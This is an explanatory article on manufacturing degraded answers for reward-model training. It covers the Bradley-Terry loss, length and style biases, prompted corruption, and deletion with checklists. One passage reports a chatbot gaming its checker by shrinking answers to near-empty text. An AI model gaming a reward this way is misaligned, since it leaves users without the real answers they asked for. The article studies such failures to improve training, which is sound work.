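# Ways of making worse answers for reward model training: what each technique degrades and what it misses

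## Preference pairs and what a degraded answer must do

A reward model is a language model trained to take an instruction and an answer and return a single score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers mostly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They also use them to pick the best of several candidate answers. In both uses, scoring mistakes affect what users read. For example, a chatbot trained with a reward model that favours length learns to write rambling answers.

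Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of one instruction and two answers, a "chosen" one labelled better and a "rejected" one labelled worse. People supply many of these labels by comparing answers from different chatbots, and language models supply many more. Another way to make a pair is to take a good answer and deliberately damage its substance while trying to leave its style alone. The damaged copy, called a content-degraded answer, becomes the rejected one. This is appealing because nobody has to judge which answer is worse, but it works only if the damage has the intended effect.

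### From a pair to a score

Something has to connect the labels to the scores. The usual choice, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default objective for reward modelling, goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r stands for the score, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one as:

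P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two answers get equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

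The size of the correction also depends on the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that each pair's effect on the model is weighted by 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 for a tie, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and under 0.01 when it leads by 5. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model very little.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the assumptions of the model behind the formula, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it makes no difference who does the labelling. The single number causes the most trouble here, because an answer can be right but curt, or wrong but well laid out, and the loss has only one scale for both correctness and style.

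### Content and style

That loss doesn't depend on why the chosen answer was preferred. The reward model can lower it by rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, whether or not the feature relates to quality.

Content, in what follows, means what an answer claims, how it gets there, and whether it does what the instruction asked. Style means features that do not by themselves make an answer better, such as length, layout, tone and confidence. (This is roughly the split between "causal" and "spurious" attributes in the work of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*.)

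People respond to both length and formatting. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the site's rankings and found that length was the dominant one. An April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, put the coefficient for length at 0.238, against 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. It also found that cheerful answers did better than neutral ones. These results are observational, and Li and colleagues note that length and real quality may go together, for instance when an answer is longer because it explains its reasoning.

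The same problem appears in the data that reward models train on. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used dataset. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. They then built test pairs that exaggerated one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked people and reward models to pick. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' picks and −0.12 with the human picks, so a mild skew in the data had become a strong preference in the models that ran against human judgment.

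Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's is an easy way to get a better and a worse answer, but the pair then reflects every difference between the two models. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for long answers, many of the chosen answers come from proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models and are more often short. Reward models can also respond to style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found scores that correlated with the recognisable styles of particular model families. The effect averaged about 1% of the variance in score ranks but reached 4–16% for individual models.

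Length bias varies between datasets, so anyone using one has to check for it. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so a model would gain very little by favouring longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), however, found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but no safer.

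*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model with this habit. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. The benchmark compares right and wrong answers, each written in plain and showy styles. The right answer is showier in "easy" comparisons, both answers share a style in "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is showier in "hard" ones. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss got 84.6% on easy, 59.5% on normal and 29.5% on hard. The questions were the same at all three levels, so most of the model's apparent competence on the easy comparisons came from style.

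Newer results are only a little better. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, which averaged 52.5% on the hard comparisons, where guessing gets 50%. On a second test, which the researchers built from human votes where style and preference conflict, the five models scored between 20% and 51%. The models have at most 8 billion parameters and several date from 2024, so the results may not represent current in-house systems, but they do show that the problem persisted after the first papers described it.

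### What a content-only pair changes

Take this instruction: a 60-watt bulb runs 5 hours a day and electricity costs $0.20 per kWh; what does it cost over 30 days? Show the working and suggest one way to spend less. A good answer would be:

> The bulb uses 0.06 kW × 5 hours = 0.3 kWh a day. Over 30 days that comes to 9 kWh, which costs $1.80 at $0.20 per kWh. Replacing it with an LED of about 9 watts would cut the cost by 85%.

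An ordinary rejected answer, from a weaker chatbot, might be "About $18. Use it less." The label is right, but a reward model could get this pair right by counting words. If the rejected answer is instead a copy of the good one with the 30-day total changed to 90 kWh, and the cost therefore changed to $18.00, the two answers otherwise have the same sentences, layout and confident tone, so the model can't tell them apart by counting words.

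The mathematics bears this out. In the usual design, the last layer of a reward model takes a long list of internal features of the answer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Xie and colleagues show that the update to those weights from one pair is proportional to

(1 − σ(gap)) × (features of chosen − features of rejected)

Features that the two answers share cancel out of the reward model's update. In a toy model with only two features, correctness and length, a chosen answer that is both more correct and longer raises both weights, and the pair gives no way to separate their effects. If the lengths are equal, only the correctness weight changes. Features inside a real model are not separated this cleanly, so the cancellation is only approximate, but it is the reason for building pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

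By the same formula, however, a pair that produces a zero update to the length weight does not lower that weight if other pairs have pushed it up. Correcting an existing style bias takes pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, or tie pairs, which label two differently styled answers as equally good.

It is also not enough to match the two answers on only one feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot against a reward model with an added penalty for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. The experiment changed the reward, not the training pairs, so it does not directly show what a badly matched pair would do, but it suggests that equalising word counts may not control other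 aspects of style.

The same paper argues on theoretical grounds that preference data alone cannot fully separate the features that matter from those that merely correlate with them. Doing so requires something more, such as a deliberate intervention. Damaging one aspect of an answer while holding the others fixed is one such intervention, so the argument, if anything, favours manufactured pairs.

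### Three demands, and why they conflict

A content-degraded answer has to meet three demands.

The degraded answer must be *truly worse*. If it is just as good, the pair contains a label error, and the loss trains the model in the wrong direction. The weighting increases the effect of label errors as the model improves. If the "rejected" answer is really better and the model correctly scores it 2 points higher, the update has a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a sound pair that the model ranks correctly by the same margin.

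A degraded answer must *keep the original's style*. If the damage has a consistent side effect, such as fewer words or a more hesitant tone, the reward model can learn that instead of the flaw. Manufactured pairs may even be worse than ordinary data in this respect, because a single technique can repeat the same side effect thousands of times.

The flaw must also be neither trivial nor undetectable. With a trivial flaw, the model soon ranks the pair correctly with high confidence, and the update shrinks to almost nothing. An undetectable flaw also produces a weak update, even if the model ranks the pair wrongly, because the two answers are nearly identical in its internal representation. Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update depends on how wrong the ranking is multiplied by how far apart the answers are in that representation. In their measurements on an established reward-model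 benchmark, the reasoning pairs, which often differ by one small mistake, were closest together and produced the weakest updates. They propose rescaling the loss to compensate for small distances, which raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% in one setting. On the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, the gain was smaller, from 29.5% to 32.5%.

Two answers that differ only in one decisive detail make the best pair for isolating content, but they are also the pair from which a reward model trained with the standard loss learns least.

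The other conflicts are easier to see in the bulb answer. Changing "about 9 watts" to "about 10 watts" keeps the style intact, but the advice is still good, so the label is probably wrong. Deleting the LED suggestion certainly makes the answer worse, since the instruction asked for one, but it also makes the answer a sentence shorter, and adding filler to restore the length would leave a different trace. Replacing the calculation with gibberish would put the label beyond dispute, but no reward model would learn much from it. Broadly, a bigger flaw makes the label safer, but it is also easier to spot and makes the style harder to preserve.

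Length is the worst confound because it partly depends on content. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that raters tend to favour thorough explanations with supporting evidence, which are naturally longer. Some builders match the lengths within each pair, but an answer that has lost something necessary should be shorter, and restoring its length introduces another edit.

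### Six ways for an answer to get worse

An answer can be worse in many ways, and a method that is good at producing one kind of flaw may be very bad at producing another. Most of the flaws that builders of these pairs aim for fall into six kinds.

| Kind of loss | What goes wrong | In the bulb answer |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A statement about the world is untrue | It claims that an equally bright LED draws about 40 watts |
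| Faulty reasoning | A step does not follow from what comes before it | It divides 9 kWh by $0.20 and gets $45 |
| Omission | Something necessary is missing, though the answer reads as complete | The line with 9 kWh is gone, and $1.80 appears from nowhere |
| Unfinished answer | The text stops before it gets to its end | It breaks off at "Over 30 days that comes to" |
| Mismatch with the instruction | The answer may be sound, but it responds to something else | It correctly works out the cost for a year, $21.90 |
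| Incoherence | The parts contradict each other or do not hang together | It finds a cost of $1.80, then offers to cut "the $3.60 bill" |

The kinds of loss overlap a little. A wrong number can be a false fact or faulty reasoning, depending on whether the answer states it outright or derives it badly. The kind of loss is also separate from the method that produced it. For example, cutting off the bulb answer right after "$1.80" causes an omission, because the remaining text reads as finished and lacks only the suggestion.

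### Five techniques

Builders have five main ways of producing these flaws. In *prompted corruption*, they ask a language model to rewrite a good answer so that a named quality gets worse. *Deletion* removes a reasoning step, a required item or a passage from inside the answer. *Truncation* cuts the answer off before its end. A *changed-instruction answer* is a good answer to an altered version of the instruction, used as a bad answer to the original. In a *rule-based edit*, a fixed program changes the answer, for example by swapping a number or negating a sentence.

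## Asking a language model to corrupt a good answer

Prompted corruption is the most flexible of the five techniques because builders can aim it at any quality they can name. Given one sentence of instructions, a language model can try to make an explanation harder to follow or a translation less idiomatic. A fixed program can swap one number for another, but it can't make either of those changes.

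A language model also writes fluent text, and it can adjust the rest of an answer to fit the flaw. Suppose a builder asks a model to make the advice in the bulb answer less accurate and to leave everything else alone. A good result would be:

> The bulb uses 0.06 kW × 5 hours = 0.3 kWh a day. Over 30 days that comes to 9 kWh, which costs $1.80 at $0.20 per kWh. Replacing it with an LED of about 45 watts would cut the cost by 25%.

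The language model changed only two numbers in the original answer and kept the length, layout and tone the same. It raised the LED's power from 9 watts to 45 and lowered the saving from 85% to 25%, which is the right figure for a drop from 60 watts to 45. If it had changed only the wattage, a reward model could have caught the mistake with arithmetic. Because the numbers are consistent, spotting the flaw takes some knowledge of light bulbs.

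Getting results like this for thousands of different questions is harder, because someone or something has to decide what to damage in each answer.

### From a question to a damaged answer

Srivastava and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, use a language model to make that decision. Their method, CROME ("causally robust reward modeling"), starts with ordinary preference pairs and takes the chosen answer through four steps. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for most of this work.

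1. **Naming the qualities.** The model receives the question and both answers. It must name five "mutually exclusive" attributes that matter for rating answers to that particular question, each with an importance weight, and the weights must add up to 1.
2. **Listing the elements.** For each attribute, the model lists five elements, meaning features of an answer that raise or lower that attribute.
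3. **Degrading the answer.** The model rewrites the chosen answer so that one attribute gets worse, then starts again from the original for the next attribute.
4. **Checking the result.** A second prompt puts the original and the rewrite side by side, and the model returns Pass or Fail.

The first step makes the method general because the criteria depend on the prompt. Gemini listed correctness, conciseness, completeness, clarity and context for a question about where the internet protocol TCP sits in a standard model of network layers. Its list for a request to translate an Italian sentence into Polish included fluency, grammar and a cultural criterion.

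A different model would have produced a somewhat different list. Srivastava and colleagues compared Gemini's attributes with those from Gemma 3 27B, a weaker open model, on 50 random questions. Two newer models counted the overlap. On average, the lists shared 3.72 of five attributes according to GPT-5.1 and 3.52 according to Gemini 3 Pro. By either count, more than a quarter of the target attributes depended on the choice of model.

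The degradation prompt in the third step supplies the question, the good answer, the name of one attribute and the elements for that attribute. The model must first identify which elements are present and whether each one strengthens or weakens the attribute. It must then distort them to make the attribute much worse while "strictly preserving" every other aspect of the answer. Before finishing, it must reread the rewrite and degrade it further if the damage is too slight. It outputs its analysis, followed by the new answer.

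The checking prompt repeats both conditions. A rewrite passes only if the attribute is noticeably weaker and nothing else has changed. The prompt explicitly rules out subtle reductions.

CROME also runs the procedure in reverse, improving the rejected answer of each pair one attribute at a time. In those pairs, the rewrite is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. If every rejected answer were a rewrite and every chosen answer an original, a reward model could learn to penalise Gemini's phrasing. As a side effect, having rewrites on both sides makes that shortcut much less effective.

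The source dataset has about 60,000 pairs. Changing five attributes in two directions gives about ten new pairs for each original, or about 600,000 in all. Most are not used for training, because the check removes some and a later filter drops those that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with confidence.

### One answer, damaged five ways

Srivastava and colleagues print a complete example that contains both good and bad edits. The user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer has a line of introduction, a table with two rows, and a closing note that global warming has many causes. The first row covers how greenhouse gases trap heat. The second covers how changes in land use, such as clearing forests, alter the water cycle, the energy balance and albedo (the share of sunlight that a surface reflects).

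Gemini gave accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. The training loss doesn't use these weights, so a pair about conciseness counts as much as a pair about accuracy. Gemini then produced five damaged copies. The original is 135 words long, not counting the symbols that draw the table.

| Attribute | What the edit did | Main kind of loss | Words |
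|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claimed that the gases "make the sky brighter" and that the two causes are one | False fact | 123 |
| Completeness | Emptied both description cells | Omission | 55 |
| Clarity | Cut the explanations of how each cause leads to warming | Omission | 100 |
| Format | Turned the table into running text | Mismatch with the instruction | 132 |
| Conciseness | Added repetition and small talk | None of the six | 218 |

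The accuracy edit is crude. It damages all five elements that Gemini had listed for accuracy, including a correct mechanism for each cause and a warning against suggesting that there is only one. The rewritten answer ends with the claim that global warming is a simple issue and that the two causes are "really the same thing", directly below a table that lists them separately, so it is incoherent as well as false. The edit also changed the tone by replacing "albedo, water cycling, and energy balance" with "the color of the ground". A reward model could rank this pair correctly from the contradiction or the childish vocabulary, even if it had not learned what greenhouse gases do.

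The completeness edit leaves a table with two labels and nothing beside them. Few people would dispute that this is worse, although it still names two causes in a table, which is literally all the user requested. The problem is that the rewrite is 59% shorter than the original, so counting words is enough to rank this pair, as it was with "About $18. Use it less."

The clarity edit is another omission. It removes the sentence about trapped heat and the example about forests, and the remaining text is still perfectly clear. In the lists of elements, explaining how each cause produces warming appears as a strength under both completeness and clarity, and explaining it correctly appears under accuracy, so deleting that explanation damages more than one attribute. The attributes overlap even though the model was told to name mutually exclusive ones.

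The same edit also removed a mistake. According to the original answer, cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest did. It usually reflects more, because forests are darker than the fields that replace them, so the degraded answer is better on this point. Prompted corruption relies on the starting answer being sound, but a "chosen" label only means that the answer was preferred to one other answer. Here, that other answer ended by referring the user to a "Table 1" that did not exist.

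Of the five edits, the format edit changes the wording least. It removes the header row and runs each label into its description, so the length hardly changes. But the introduction still refers to a table that is no longer there, so besides not following the request, the answer is slightly incoherent.

The conciseness edit makes the answer 61% longer. It opens with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" and repeats several times that global warming has many causes. It also adds a correct explanation, that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation and keep it from escaping into space, which some readers would count as an improvement. Then it explains the forest example by adding that without trees the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". This introduces a contradiction that nobody asked for, because in the previous sentence the land reflects less.

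### When style counts as quality

Two of these five attributes, format and conciseness, are close to formatting and length, which Srivastava and colleagues elsewhere give as examples of spurious features. In a comparison where they had CROME target a fixed list of superficial features, including length and formatting, the resulting reward model did worse.

Removing a table that the user asked for makes the answer's content worse, because the answer no longer follows the instruction. If the user hadn't asked for a table, removing it would change only the style, and the pair would teach the reward model to favour tables.

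Conciseness is harder to defend, since the user set no limit on length. A pair in which the longer answer loses helps counter length bias, but it teaches the reward model little about recognising bad content. If some of the padding is useful, as the line about infrared radiation arguably is, the pair also penalises useful information.

CROME degrades whichever attributes the language model lists as important to each question. This is sensible in principle, because a table is essential to some answers and decorative in others. But the lists can include formatting, so a builder who wants pairs that differ only in content has to inspect them or forbid certain attributes.

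One worked example can't establish how often the edits go off target. Srivastava and colleagues report that the two answers in a pair are generally closer in length across their dataset than in the original pairs, so the gap between 55 and 218 words is probably extreme. Their graph pools all the attributes, though, so it doesn't show whether completeness edits tend to be short and conciseness edits long. They acknowledge that the edits also change some stylistic features, and they add tie pairs to counteract this.

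The example is weaker evidence for the checking step. All five degradations passed, although the instructions call for a Fail whenever another attribute changes, and at least three of the five clearly changed another one. The check did fail one of the five upgrades in the same example, but for the degradations it tested whether the answer had got worse and did little to confirm that the other attributes had stayed the same.

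### Prompts with fewer instructions

A builder can also simply ask a language model for a bad answer, without the steps CROME takes to limit what gets worse. *Cooper* (2025), which describes a way of training a reward model together with the model it scores, includes a prompt of this kind for mathematics. The prompt gives a language model a problem and a correct solution, and asks it to write a "completely incorrect and misleading" one. The reasoning must be wrong throughout, and the conclusion must be wrong too. The solution should still look like a real attempt, use plausible-sounding information and be about as long as the correct one.

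This approach suits mathematics better than most subjects because a maths problem usually has one right answer, so a program can confirm that the new conclusion is wrong. The prompt also mentions length explicitly, whereas CROME's degradation prompt covers it only under "all other aspects".

The drawback is that the two solutions may differ in almost every line. If only the last multiplication in the bulb answer were wrong, the earlier steps would be the same in both solutions and would cancel out of the reward model's update. If every step is wrong, the reward model can rank the pair correctly from the most obvious error alone, without learning to detect the others. The instructions also conflict, because reasoning that is wrong at every step seldom stays plausible for long.

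A builder can instead specify the error. For the bulb answer, the builder might tell the model to make one unit conversion mistake and carry it through the rest of the calculation. The model would then treat 60 watts as 0.6 kW, giving 3 kWh a day, 90 kWh over 30 days and a bill of $18.00. This lets the builder control the number and kind of errors, and ask for equal shares of unit mistakes, false facts and missing conditions across a dataset.

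Someone has to write the list of errors, though, and not every error fits every answer. The bulb answer contains no dates, so a model told to get a date wrong would have to add one, perhaps by claiming that LEDs went on sale in 1935. The rejected answer would then contain a sentence with no counterpart in the chosen one. CROME avoids this problem by basing its lists of elements on the question, but this requires two extra calls to a model before any rewriting begins.

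Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took an intermediate approach in *AutoMetrics*. They had a language model propose ways to degrade outputs for a whole dataset, such as a collection of travel plans, and then apply them. They did this to test automatic evaluators they had built to predict human ratings, not to train reward models. A good evaluator should lower its score when an output gets worse.

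They also made a control group, which the other two prompts lack. From a fixed list of harmless changes, a model rephrased outputs, reordered them, swapped in synonyms or altered the style, with the quality meant to stay the same. This gave two measures:

sensitivity = share of outputs where score(degraded) < score(original)

stability = 1 − average of |score(original) − score(harmlessly edited)|

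Measuring stability as well as sensitivity helps identify evaluators that mark down any edited text, since they would have perfect sensitivity but poor stability.

On three datasets, covering simplified sentences, chatbot answers and travel plans, the evaluators scored the degraded output lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases. Guessing would give about 50%. Ryan and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence for their evaluators, but the rate also depends on how severe the damage was, since an evaluator will catch nearly all errors if they are blatant enough. In the remaining cases, up to 19% on the worst dataset, the measure can't show whether the evaluator overlooked real damage or the edit did none. If such edits are used for training, the same ambiguity ends up in the labels.

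### How corruption goes wrong

A model asked to corrupt a good answer can introduce absurd errors, such as a gas that warms the planet by brightening the sky. The prompts encourage such errors, so lack of skill is not the only cause. CROME's degradation prompt requires significant damage, and more of it if the first attempt is too mild. The check then rejects anything subtle. Together, the prompt and the check favour answers that any reward model would easily recognise as worse, but a later filter discards pairs that are too easy. The remaining errors fall in a fairly narrow range, where the checking model notices them but an ordinary reward model cannot rank the pair with confidence.

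For the bulb answer, "an LED of about 600 watts" and "an LED of about 11 watts" would fall outside the band on opposite sides, while the 45-watt version probably falls inside it. To get more mistakes inside the band, a builder can ask the model for one that a hurried but competent person might make and give an example of the right size.

*Hedged and self-announced errors.* Developers train chatbots to be accurate and candid, so a model told to mislead may only partly comply. It may write that an LED "might save around 25%, though some sources give higher figures". The hedge softens the error and makes the answer less confident, and if this happens often, the reward model learns to penalise caution. A model may also add a note saying that the figure is deliberately wrong, in which case the reward model learns only to penalise such notes.

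CROME has the model write its analysis before the new answer, which gives it a place to discuss the error, but a program must then separate the two. If the separation fails, the rejected answer will contain a description of the error. The prompt in *Cooper* restricts the output to the solution process and the answer, leaving no separate place for that discussion. With either format, a simple search for words such as "incorrect", "deliberately" and "degraded" will catch the most obvious cases.

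Sometimes the model refuses to write a misleading answer, and it is most likely to do so when the question is about medicine or safety. A refusal is worse than a good answer to a harmless question, so labeling it as the worse answer would be correct, but a few thousand such pairs would teach the reward model that refusing is bad in general. Standard refusals are easy to find and remove. Answers that the model returns with only a few synonyms changed are harder to catch because they look like ordinary rewrites.

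Harmful requests raise a further difficulty. One test question that Srivastava and colleagues discuss is how to plan a kidnapping, and the good answer is a one-line refusal. To make that answer worse in substance, a model would have to supply the plan. This may be why the heading of CROME's degradation prompt limits it to questions that don't concern safety.

*Changes that leave the answer correct.* A model can follow its instructions and still fail to do any harm. Suppose it has orders to get the reasoning wrong and writes:

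> The bulb uses 0.06 kW ÷ 5 hours = 0.012 kWh a day. Over 30 days that comes to 0.36 kWh, which costs $1.80 at $0.20 per kWh.

The first step divides where it should multiply, and so does the last, which calculates 0.36 ÷ 0.20 = 1.80. The two errors cancel, so the final cost is right even though the working is wrong. A program that compares only the final cost would classify this answer as correct and discard a pair that could have taught the reward model something about reasoning. But if the pair were meant to teach the difference between a right and a wrong result, its label would be false because both answers reach the right result.

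Even the 45-watt answer is open to this objection. Shops do sell 45-watt LEDs, and replacing a 60-watt bulb with one would cut the cost by 25%, so the sentence is literally true. It is still much worse advice, because the user misses most of the possible saving, but the claim is false only if the reader assumes that the new bulb is as bright as the old one. The builder could fix this by having the model write "an equally bright LED of about 45 watts", and would then need to add "equally bright" to the good answer too.

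## Deleting steps, requirements or endings

Most of the trouble with prompted corruption comes from the text that the language model adds. Deleting text from a good answer avoids this because the remaining sentences keep their original wording and tone, and there are no refusals or confessions to filter out.

Removal is also easy to automate and control. A short program can drop one sentence from each of a million answers, the builder knows exactly what is missing, and removing more text usually does more damage. The main drawback is that the worse answer is almost always shorter.

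Deleting text can still leave visible traces. Without its first sentence, the bulb answer opens with "Over 30 days that comes to 9 kWh", and "that" no longer refers to anything. Fixing this means writing new text, which gives up part of the advantage of deletion. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining what reward models respond to, includes a prompt that keeps such repairs small. A language model receives the phrases to edit and may change them and the text immediately around them, but it may not add facts or improve the answer in other ways. It then checks that the target is gone. If it can't make a clean edit, it returns nothing, which is better than a bad pair.

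### Removing a reasoning step

A missing step can matter very little. Deleting five words from the middle of the bulb answer leaves "Over 30 days that costs $1.80 at $0.20 per kWh." The sentence is still grammatical and correct, and readers can recover the missing 9 kWh by multiplying 0.3 by 30. Some readers would prefer this version. Deleting the first sentence as well does real damage, because the answer then gives $1.80 without the working the user asked to see.

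So a step is worth deleting if something later depends on it and the reader can't easily recover it. A program that picks steps at random ignores both conditions. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) used random deletion in *ROSCOE* to test automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. They took correct worked solutions from six datasets covering maths, logic and common sense, and damaged half of them with 12 rules. One rule removes a step, so a solution with steps 1, 2 and 3 is left with steps 2 and 3. Other rules repeat, shuffle or negate steps.

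A useful score should separate damaged solutions from intact ones. Of the scores that used only the problem and the solution, the one with the widest coverage detected 10 of the 12 kinds of damage. It missed removed steps, which none of these scores detected consistently across the datasets. Scores that compared the solution with the correct one did much better, and between them they detected every kind of damage.

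The scores may be poor at detecting gaps, or many of the removed steps may not have mattered. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The difference is crucial for training data, because an answer that lost only an unimportant step would be wrongly labeled as worse.

Golovneva and colleagues also had five experts mark the errors in solutions written by language models. A missing step was the most common error in all five datasets, affecting 396 of 965 solutions. The models were from the GPT-3 generation, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. The experts counted a step as missing only if the solution lacked information it needed to reach the correct answer. Deleting a step from a finished solution usually leaves the correct answer in place, so it produces a milder flaw than the one the experts counted.

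*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a training set containing 20,000 synthetic errors for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Some of the errors are missing prerequisites, where a step relies on something the solution never established, though the step's conclusion may still be true. These errors suit step-by-step scoring because the model can learn that one step lacks support without also having to learn that the whole answer is bad.

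Deleting an unnecessary step improves a solution, so a builder who labels the shorter version as worse gets the label backwards. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, treats redundancy as a type of error and prompts a language model to insert an unnecessary step C into a sound inference from A to B. Deleting C would improve such a solution, just as deleting the small talk would improve the padded copy of the global warming answer.

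### Removing something the instruction asked for

The instruction often specifies what a good answer must contain, which gives the builder a firmer basis for choosing what to delete. For example, the bulb question requires the cost, the working and one way to spend less, so an answer without the LED sentence is clearly incomplete.

A checklist makes this repeatable:

1. Turn the instruction into a list of separate requirements.
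2. Confirm that the good answer meets all of them.
3. Choose one requirement and delete every passage that meets it.
4. Confirm that the shortened answer fails that requirement and still meets the others.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which builds checklists for questions about images, gives useful principles for the first step. Each item should cover one point, the items together should cover everything important in the question, and none should be redundant or a matter of taste. When a trusted answer is available, the model must also confirm that the answer meets every essential item before finalising the list. The one-point rule is especially useful for deletion, because an answer could fail an item like "gives the cost and shows the working" by leaving out either part, and the builder wouldn't know which part was missing.

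Applied to the bulb answer, the checklist separates harmless deletions from harmful ones:

| Text removed | Gives the cost? | Shows the working? | Suggests a saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at $0.20 per kWh" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "comes to 9 kWh, which" | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| The first sentence and "comes to 9 kWh, which" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The LED sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything after "9 kWh" | No | Partly | No |

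The first row loses only a price the user supplied, so it shouldn't become a rejected answer. The second is too doubtful to use. The third and fourth are safe to use, and each fails exactly one requirement.

A checklist can also produce a score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each requirement a weight and marks it 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A natural way to combine the marks is:

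score = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

If the cost has a weight of 3 and the other two requirements have a weight of 1 each, deleting either the working or the LED tip lowers the score from 1 to 0.8. An ordinary preference pair would label both copies as worse than the original, but the paper points out that this label doesn't identify which requirement failed. The builder already knows which one was deleted, and can keep that information or use it to balance the dataset.

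The checklist has to include the main question. *LIFT* (2026) describes a chatbot trained against a checker that looked only at constraints on wording. Its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 training steps, because short, empty answers could satisfy the constraints. That experiment trained a chatbot, not a reward model, but a builder whose checklist also omits the main question could delete the $1.80 along with the target without noticing.

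Builders can get an answer with a missing requirement without deleting any of its text. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, start with an instruction and add requirements one at a time. The answer written just before a requirement joins the instruction becomes the bad example for that requirement, and the answer written just after becomes the good one. (This is halfway to a changed-instruction answer.) Their reward model takes an answer and a single requirement and estimates the probability f that the answer meets it. It trains on:

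loss = −log f(answer written with the requirement) − log(1 − f(answer written without it))

The text reads naturally and has no gaps to repair, but the two answers may differ throughout. The label can also be wrong, because a chatbot asked only for the bulb's running cost might suggest an LED anyway. Such errors seem to have been uncommon, as Ren and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between their labels and human annotation.

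They then used the reward model to train chatbots, alongside programs that checked requirements such as formatting. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. When the reward model judged every requirement without the programs, the reasoning model reached 67.5. Training also included maths and science problems, so the gains can't all be attributed to the dropped requirements, but this is fairly good evidence that a model can learn something useful from them.

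A reward model can detect a missing requirement only if its score depends on the instruction, and that dependence may be weak. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution. This suggests that reward models detect a gap in the reasoning more easily than an unanswered request. However, the paper measured the size of the change regardless of direction, so the result doesn't prove that the models gave incomplete solutions lower scores.

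### Removing a supporting passage

Answers also contain evidence, examples and warnings that the instruction never mentioned, such as "of about 9 watts" in the bulb answer. Without that phrase the advice is still sound, but the user can't see where the 85% comes from and doesn't know which LED to buy. This version would still pass the checklist above, so the builder has to decide whether the loss matters.

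Language models don't agree well on how important a detail is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, using a written grading guide, reached 0.66 on a larger set of details.

The grading was part of a larger project to build 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one flaw. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered one. Deleting facts was hard because the notes repeat themselves. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, as did over half of the critical details that a note-taker might plausibly get wrong. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check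 by a panel of models. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A program that deletes one sentence per answer would have left many of these facts in place and still labelled the copies as worse.

A general check for damage may not work on deletions. Fox and colleagues also used the notes to test eight designs for a language-model judge, which read the consultation transcript and scored the note. Depending on the design, the judges gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing gets 50%. They suggest this is because an omission leaves the judge no text to examine.

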